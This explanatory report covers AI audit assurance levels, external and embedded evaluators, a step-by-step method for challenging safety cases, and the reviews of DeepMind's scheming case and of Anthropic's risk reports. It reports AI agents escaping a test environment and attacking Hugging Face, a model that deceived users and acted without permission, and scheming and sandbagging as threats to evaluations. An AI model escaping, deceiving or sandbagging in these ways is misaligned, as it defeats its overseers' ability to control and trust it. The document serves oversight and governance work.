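Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion. The level measures confidence in the finding, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
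|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Much of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; about $1 million or more | Parts of the system's inner workings, safety cases, decision records and staff in several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical and nobody is deceiving them |
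| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

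A typical conclusion at AAL-1 would be that auditors found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests and check that it followed its own release rules. They could expect to catch a company deliberately deceiving them, for example by hiding a small training run, only at AAL-4.

Higher levels also guard against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test a company's public chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company might change a filter after the test. Two components might be safe alone but dangerous together. Or the public product might be well defended while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are stored on a poorly protected server.

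The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested soon. Several of its writers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so might gain from greater demand. But the paper's scale also shows how little a brief audit can establish. SecureBio's four days with Astra were shorter than even a typical AAL-1 audit.

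### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

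The board committee is the most useful part for an appraiser, because it can receive the findings above the level of the managers who want to release the model. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses only whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An alarm can work as intended and still miss the most dangerous behaviour, so an auditor who confirms that it works has not judged whether the safety case supports its conclusion.

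The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It also leaves most of the checklist open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can pick its own auditor and negotiate its own terms.

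The White House later added dates, announcing after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company could therefore choose its auditor before the committee that oversees the auditor has met. A board that wants the committee to make the appointment will have to convene it early.

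### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation, to combine an outsider's distance with an insider's knowledge. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic adds that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

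On the same day more than 100 AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported, they set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with them.
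- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture does not meet the condition on other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with the firm nine months earlier, with a practice dedicated to its model Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture earns money by helping other companies use Claude, so it could lose customers if Claude were found unsafe, even if Anthropic never put pressure on the evaluators. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not reply, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it.

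Choosing Accenture would still have advantages, though a large firm that did not sell services based on Claude would offer them too. Accenture can supply far more people than the small non-profits that do most of this work, and it has seen how businesses use AI in practice. Losing one client would also hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator with only two or three.

Anthropic funds the arrangement directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. However much the evaluators can see, direct funding alone would keep the arrangement below AAL-3, which requires someone other than the audited company to pay. The partnership is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic has promised more evaluators. It has been discussing a role for METR,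 which would use its own funds.

Critics can still dispute an appraiser's independence when it has non-profit funding. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An owner who wants critics to believe the result could appoint two appraisers with different funders and connections, and publish both reports.

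### OpenAI's contracts with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

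The terms of Apollo's contract with OpenAI are mixed. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These terms on redaction and publication come close to the checklist.

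Its terms on access to staff are weaker. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer describes a problem that left no written record, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them, though Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined.

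Transluce may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will monitor training runs, but it will also help fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Much of that work is supplementation, so Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge later whether the fixes worked. The parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the magazine's verdict with care, but the magazine's main objections concern terms that OpenAI and the assessors themselves announced.

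### What the law requires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be would change this. No such law existed at the time of the accord. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any.

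The European Union goes further, but indirectly. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying its AI Act commit to independent external evaluation, which the Act itself does not require. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the Act. Brundage and colleagues note two gaps. The commitment applies only if a company can find qualified assessors, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when their paper appeared in January 2026.

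## Challenging a safety case, step by step

Even with enough access and time, a challenger who starts with the owner's argument tends to think only about the dangers the owner has already considered, so the procedure below leaves the argument until the third step. It adapts the recommendations in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, whose six reviewers tried most of these steps themselves.

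1. Fix the decision that the case has to support, its scope and the boundary of the system.
2. List the ways harm could occur before reading the owner's list.
3. Check whether each step of the argument follows from what supports it.
4. Record every doubt as a defeater, attached to the point it attacks.
5. Weigh the evidence.
6. Write counter-cases, which argue that the safety case does not justify the decision.
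7. Classify each doubt as removed, accepted or fatal.

### The decision and the dangers

A safety case can be strong enough for one decision and too weak for another. At the invented hospital, the challengers are a radiologist and a statistician from elsewhere. They first ask what the medical director has to decide, which is whether the AI may rank adult chest X-rays for the next twelve months. A two-week trial in which someone checks the whole queue every evening would need much less evidence.

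They then draw the boundary of the system. The claim is about waiting times, so they need to include the scanners, the network and the radiologists as well as the AI. If they include only the AI, they will look at rankings instead. With a frontier model, they must decide whether "the model" includes the tools, long-term memory and filters around it. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell which of these its case covered.

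Next, each challenger works alone to list ways patients could be harmed, because a group that starts by talking tends to follow whoever speaks first. Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone has missed. Suppose the radiologist lists 12 hazards and the statistician lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The statistician has found half of the radiologist's hazards. If the statistician has also found half of all hazards, the total is about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones.

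The challengers open the owner's list only at this point. Any hazard the owner left out may be a defeater, and any hazard that only the owner thought of shows where the challengers need to learn more.

### The argument and the excluded test images

For each step of the argument, the challengers ask whether the conclusion could be false even if everything supporting it were true. At the hospital, the AI might rank every image well enough for the normal workload, but one radiologist covers two sites on Sundays, so an urgent image in the middle of the queue might wait until Monday night. The challengers record this doubt as a defeater of the assumption that the real queue moves like the test queue. Their register lists who raised it, what evidence would settle it and, later, who closed it and why.

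The statistician then asks the manufacturer for the list of images it used in development. Of the 3,000 test images, 600 are on that list. The manufacturer had used them for tuning, which means adjusting the AI's settings until it ranked those images well. The AI will therefore probably rank them well again, even if it ranks new images badly.

Weighing evidence means asking how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one AI misses 0.5 urgent images in 1,000, which would satisfy the hospital's claim, and another misses 2 in 1,000, which would not. The better AI is about 90 times as likely as the worse one to get through 3,000 new images without a miss. With 2,400 new images, it is only about 37 times as likely. The 600 tuning images add almost no evidence, because either AI would probably miss none of the images its makers had tuned it to rank.

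The rule of three now gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/2,400, or 1.25 in 1,000. The hospital claimed fewer than 1 in 1,000, so the test no longer supports the claim, although the AI is no more dangerous than before and its true miss rate may well be low enough.

The hospital could test 600 new images. If the AI misses none, the bound returns to 1 in 1,000. But even the better of the two AIs would have about a 26% chance of missing at least one, and after one miss the hospital would need about 4,750 images in total to support the claim. It should fix the number of new images in advance, because stopping as soon as the figures look good would make the bound too optimistic. The statistician should also search the remaining 2,400 images for other X-rays of patients whose images the manufacturer used in tuning, because comparing file names would not find them.

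Another option is to weaken the claim to fit the evidence. That may be reasonable, but the medical director then has to decide whether the higher risk is acceptable. Whoever wrote the case should not make that decision by changing a number in the claim.

### Counter-cases and the final classification

Doubts listed separately in a register can each look minor. A counter-case connects them into an argument with its own claim and evidence. The hospital's challengers might claim that the ranking will make an urgent image wait more than a day on some Sundays. Their evidence would be the staff rota, records of Sundays when nobody reached the end of the queue, and the fact that the test assumed a normal workload. The owner then has to answer the whole argument and cannot just explain away one piece.

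At the end, every doubt falls into one of three classes. Refuting a doubt, or changing the case or the system to meet it, removes it. A residual doubt counts as accepted once the decision-maker has agreed to it in writing. A doubt is fatal if it is too serious to accept and nobody has answered it. The hospital's register might look like this:

| Doubt | What it attacks | Response | Classification |
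|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer tuned the AI on 600 test images | The evidence | None yet; the bound is 1.25 in 1,000 | Fatal |
| All test images came from one make of scanner | The claim that test images resemble the hospital's | The hospital limits the ranking to that make | Removed |
| One radiologist covers two sites on Sundays | The claim that the queue moves as it did in the test | The hospital adds a second reader on Sundays | Removed |
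| The AI is out of service for about an hour a month | The claim about waiting times | Radiologists read in order of arrival; the medical director accepts the short delay | Accepted |

A fatal doubt need not end the project. Here, a test on 600 new images without a miss would remove the doubt. A doubt still open when the decision is due should count as fatal unless the decision-maker accepts it. Otherwise, an owner could defeat a challenge by waiting. The author may propose closing a doubt, and the challenger who raised it should check the answer. If they cannot agree, the matter goes to whoever settles disputes.

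### Who should search, and which doubts come first

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends using challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. It calls this a "dialectical method" because the case improves through argument and reply.

It makes sense to search in stages, starting with the team that writes the case, since it can fix many faults with little effort. Colleagues from outside the project come next, and outsiders last. The outsiders should make their own list before they are shown the earlier register, or they are likely to miss the same faults as the people before them. Anthropic used all three groups for a report on whether its models might sabotage human efforts. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage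 Risk Report*, together with one review by two Anthropic colleagues and another by METR.

Challengers may find more doubts than anyone has time to resolve. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by how much they would lower confidence in the main claim, whether they would break the logic of the argument, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work they would take to resolve. The doubt about the tuning images ranks near the top of the hospital's list, because comparing two lists of files takes an afternoon and a match would defeat the claim.

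Barrett and colleagues also calculated how small doubts compound in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%.

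A real case has many more than seven components, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be so confident in judgements about the future. The figures would improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, so that the conclusion still held if one failed. Barrett and colleagues think the numbers are hard to defend but that producing them improves the case. A decision-maker should therefore be suspicious of a single overall percentage and ask which components are weakest.

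### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because doing so would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of the two.

The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, with some of its own defeaters, and for releasing its tests. But they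 set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

Two of them checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The most damaging objection was to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In the CrowdStrike outage, one faulty update got past ordinary controls and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. If a misaligned model with similar access would not need exceptional stealth either, showing that Gemini lacks it does not show that Gemini is safe, and DeepMind's conclusion rests only on the model's lack of situational awareness.

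CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers set for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur might have to hide preparations that an honest engineer would not. Still, CrowdStrike is enough to refute DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found little support for that premise beyond a short comparison with human employees.

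They then weighed DeepMind's test results by asking whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether it would also do badly in real use. For both stealth and situational awareness, the reviewers found "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked the specific abilities DeepMind tested, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. DeepMind's conclusion depends on the second claim. The reviewers gave grades instead of numbers because probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work found it a useful discipline but did not directly use the results, so a team short of time could reasonably do it more briefly.

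The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases:

- **Tests alone cannot show that the abilities are absent.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its tests of situational awareness were narrow, its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and the model might have different tools or more memory in real use.
- **The case relies too much on human oversight.** DeepMind did not specify what that oversight consists of. AI systems can work faster than employees, produce more than people can check and make the same mistake in many places at once. Overseers also get tired of alarms and may trust a machine too readily.
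- **The case covers only the product.** Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries also require evidence about how an organisation develops and runs its systems. A test shows how a model behaved on one occasion, and cannot show that the company will keep its safeguards working.

DeepMind acknowledged several defeaters but expected its case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks from these defeaters or explain why those risks were acceptable. The defeaters were therefore still open, as the hospital's register uses the term.

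Some of the criticism is hard to judge because there was only one round of review, and DeepMind may have had good answers that it had no chance to give. The reviewers spent time building a description of the system and a list of dangers because DeepMind had not published its own. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Their list of dangers was less independent than it could have been because they had read DeepMind's argument before drawing it up.

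The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps using mostly public material, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. Four person-months for one round would be hard to fit into the release schedule of a company that gives some evaluators less than a week. The reviewers do not settle how many rounds a case needs.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has worked more closely with a developer, publishing five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The risk reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases, since Anthropic uses them to argue from evidence that the risk from its models is low.

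For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. Both organisations revised their texts during the review. METR agreed that the risk was low, although one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence, and it found the redactions justified on balance.

That kind of exchange improves a report, but it can also hide what was wrong with the first version. In its next two reviews, METR therefore published separate verdicts on the original and revised texts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The public version did not yet include the revisions, so METR promised another review if Anthropic published something materially different.

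The sharpest disagreement came in May, over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, but the survey was small, its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

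METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. The hospital is in a similar position with its 2,400 images, because the claim may be true even though the case for it has failed. A reviewer should report separately on whether the claim is true and whether the case supports it. If METR had published only its agreement about the risk, Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its survey, and a later report might have used the same weak method for a more dangerous model.

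Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had much less evidence, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The veto is a problem even though Anthropic did not use it, because the public cannot learn much from seeing only good reviews when a company can suppress bad ones.

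The November review drew on far more evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they had not.

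Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this threshold is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then. METR estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is well inside that range, so the estimate alone couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. A cautious owner would start the extra protections before this was settled, because waiting for certainty could mean starting too late.

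### What to do about redacted evidence

The reviews also show how redactions can limit a challenge. In the 2026 sabotage review, METR (2026) could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and assess whether the cuts were reasonable. The problem was larger in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

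Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a serious reason, but withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

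A reader who cannot see the redacted material can still ask four questions about it:

- Did the challenger see everything that the owner removed?
- Does the public text disclose that something is missing?
- Does it explain what part the missing evidence plays in the argument?
- Would the conclusion stand without that evidence?

METR's November assessment does well on the first three questions. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment does less well on the fourth question. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so the public has to take it largely on METR's word. Mother Jones' *The AI safety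 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". A second outside team with the same access could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its sabotage report during METR's review in early 2026. In May, METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey as well. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes changes to the threshold for automated AI research, its redaction rules and how it has such reports reviewed. METR had been examining these matters, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to change them. After the November assessment, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI was improving and where it stood against its safety policy.

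A reviewer who only reads a safety case and exchanges drafts with its owner can find a bad inference, but will probably believe a false statement of fact. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. A risk report that relies on monitoring needs this kind of test, just as the hospital needed somebody to compare the manufacturer's image lists.

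### Signs of a failing challenge

An owner can follow all seven steps on paper without learning anything. A board or regulator can look for these signs in the register and the history of the case:

- **No defeater ever changes the case.** A very good case might survive one challenge intact. If five cases in a row do, the challengers are probably too weak, too friendly or too late. Changes of wording do not count.
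- **Reviewers see only finished text.** They should be able to compare an early draft with the final version.
- **Authors close doubts about their own work.** The register should name somebody else who checked each answer, and record what evidence persuaded them.
- **Every doubt concerns the document.** If nobody has asked for raw data, watched the system in use or tried to break a safeguard, the challengers have tested only how well the author writes.
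- **Nobody reviews the accepted doubts as a whole.** Ten small delays may be unacceptable together.

An owner who suspects that a challenge has become a formality can test it by planting an error. The hospital's quality department could put 50 tuning images back into the test set, tell only the medical director, and see whether the challengers notice. It should remove the images before anyone relies on the case. If the challengers miss the planted error, they have probably missed real ones too, and the hospital should have other people redo their earlier reviews.

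## Deciding disputes and hearing appeals

The owner and the challenger will sometimes be unable to agree about a doubt. At the invented hospital, the challengers want to exclude the 600 test images that the manufacturer used for tuning, and the manufacturer wants to keep them. Someone has to decide, and the losing side should be able to appeal.

### Who decides, and what to write down

The appraiser should decide whether the images count as evidence, and the medical director should decide whether the hospital may use the AI. If the director made both decisions, they might declare the images sound, and the doubt about them would be removed from the register. When the decisions are separate, the director can still allow the AI to be used, but has to accept the doubt in writing.

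This works only if the appraiser did not raise the doubt. If the same person both challenges and appraises, a second reviewer should rule on any finding the owner contests.

The hospital's record of the dispute might look like this:

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | The manufacturer tuned the AI on 600 of the 3,000 test images. Without them, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.25 in 1,000 and the claim fails. |
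| Owner's reply | Tuning changed a single setting and made no difference to the result. |
| Decision | The appraiser excludes the images. The medical director refuses use. |
| Reasons | Nobody can show how the AI would have ranked the 600 images without tuning, and the hospital can collect new ones. |
| Residual doubt accepted by | Nobody |
| Reopen if | A test on new images produces no misses |

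The owner should write its own reply, since a challenger's summary may leave out the owner's best point. The reasons need enough detail for a stranger to test them. Anyone who disagrees should be able to add a dissent under their own name. Corrections should appear as new dated entries, because after an accident people will be tempted to rewrite the old ones.

The last row matters because a good reason for accepting a risk can stop being valid. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions may invalidate that justification. The framework assigns responsibility to two OpenAI companies and to boards, but it does not name a person who accepts the remaining risk. A hospital or developer that copies this practice should also name that person.

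### Safety cases and reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, after its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It still described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, researchers had to link every research job involving AI agents to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

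OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages for a model: research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewers assess whether its protections, taken together, are enough for what it can do and what it can reach. OpenAI says these determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so this further review is not automatic.

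The people above the reviewers are mostly insiders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

That committee is the most independent of the three. It belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and can require safeguards or stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this testimony but doubts that the committee can do its job. All its members are part-time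 directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In September 2026, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the committee oversees.

Internal challenge at OpenAI can succeed. In late September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found that the model deceived users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission. But Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Cancelling the release served both safety and commercial interest, so it is little evidence of what happens when the two conflict.

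A researcher who objects to a release could appeal to the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee has already approved the release, its members would be reviewing their own decision, so the appeal should go to someone else. Outside assessors also need a way to appeal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "Oversight and dispute resolution" among the protocols for the four organisations it signed up in November. Before signing such a protocol, an assessor should check who decides when the two sides cannot agree, and whether that person works for the company.

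### Three kinds of appeal

An owner can appeal against an adverse finding, a challenger or employee against an approval, and a person harmed by the system against what it did to them. A single procedure for all of them would best suit the owner, which has the documents, the lawyers and the time. An employee may know more about the danger but can lose their job by raising it, and a patient whose X-ray waited three days may not know that an AI ranked it.

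The deadlines below are recommendations for an organisation the size of a hospital.

| | Owner against an adverse finding | Challenger or employee against approval | Person harmed by the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may bring it | The manufacturer or the hospital | A challenger, or anyone who works on or with the system | The person, a relative or a representative |
| Grounds | An error of fact, ignored evidence, a reviewer's conflict of interest, or a restriction out of proportion to the risk | An unanswered doubt, withheld evidence, or a residual doubt accepted without good reason | A wrong output, a harmful delay, or no adequate explanation |
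| Who hears it | A panel from outside the hospital | A panel that the project's managers did not choose | A clinician who did not rely on the output, then an outside panel |
| Deadline to appeal | 10 working days | 10 working days, or any time if new evidence appears | 12 months after learning of the harm |
| Deadline to decide | 20 working days | 10 working days | 30 working days |
| Does the system run meanwhile? | The refusal or restriction stays in force | New use waits; existing use continues with extra checks unless serious harm is plausible | Yes, unless others face the same danger, but a human rechecks this person's case at once |

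The party with the evidence should have to produce it. An owner who contests a finding should show why it is wrong. A patient should only have to show that something went wrong and that the AI may have been involved. The hospital should then have to produce the ranking, the time and the software version.

A panel needs the power to confirm a decision, change it or send it back, but it should not redo the whole appraisal. It should rehear a complaint only if there is new evidence. Accepting a residual doubt remains the medical director's job.

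### Whether to suspend a system during an appeal

An appeal won after the damage is done does little for the people harmed. Suspending a system during an appeal also gives its owner a reason to answer questions quickly, because an owner whose system keeps running gains from every week of delay. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack supports caution. Nobody had filed an appeal, but the company kept a system running while a serious doubt about it was open. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test of their hacking ability, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain recounts that agents then got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

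Suspending the AI can also do harm. Suppose the hospital sees 100 urgent X-rays a week, and 2% of them wait more than a day when nobody ranks the queue. During a four-week appeal, about eight patients would wait too long. The worst miss rate consistent with the 2,400 valid test images is 1.25 in 1,000 urgent images. If the AI ranked the queue and missed images at that rate, the expected number of patients waiting too long would be 0.5. The AI has failed to meet the hospital's claim, but it may still be much better than no ranking. This comparison assumes that the test images resemble the hospital's own, which the manufacturer would have to defend too.

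Automatic suspension would also let a competitor or opponent stop any system by filing a complaint. Inside a company, it could make retaliation more likely, because managers would have a strong reason to discourage employee appeals if every one held up a launch.

The defaults in the table therefore depend on what is already happening. A refusal stands while the owner appeals, and a new system waits a few days while an employee appeals. A system already in use continues unless the harm could be serious. The panel should be able to change any of these defaults within two working days, for example by allowing limited use with a human check. Waiting is most valuable when nobody can undo a release. For example, a company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, although it can withdraw one that runs on its own servers.

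### Appeals in certification and EU law

Organisations that certify products and management systems have handled appeals for decades. Two international standards govern these organisations, ISO/IEC 17065 for products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems. Under both, only the client whose product or system is under assessment can make an "appeal", while anybody else can make a complaint. A certification body must record each appeal, gather the evidence it needs, and tell the client the result. People who had no part in the original work must decide the appeal or approve the decision.

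To limit conflicts of interest, ISO/IEC 17065 bars anyone who has worked for a client or advised it from deciding that client's appeal for two years afterwards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from treating a client worse because it appealed. Neither standard sets a deadline or specifies whether a certificate stays valid during an appeal, so a hospital or AI company that borrows these rules has to add both. The appeal panel still belongs to the certification body, which has a reputation to protect and a paying client to keep.

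The European Union's AI Act provides for all three kinds of appeal, but unevenly. Article 44(3) concerns notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, and give reasons, unless the provider fixes the problem in time. An appeal procedure must be available for decisions to issue certificates as well as to withdraw them, but the article does not specify who may appeal, who hears the appeal or how long it may take.

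Under Article 85, any person or organisation, including an employee or a patient, can complain to a market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on sale) if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the person to a decision on their own case or to compensation.

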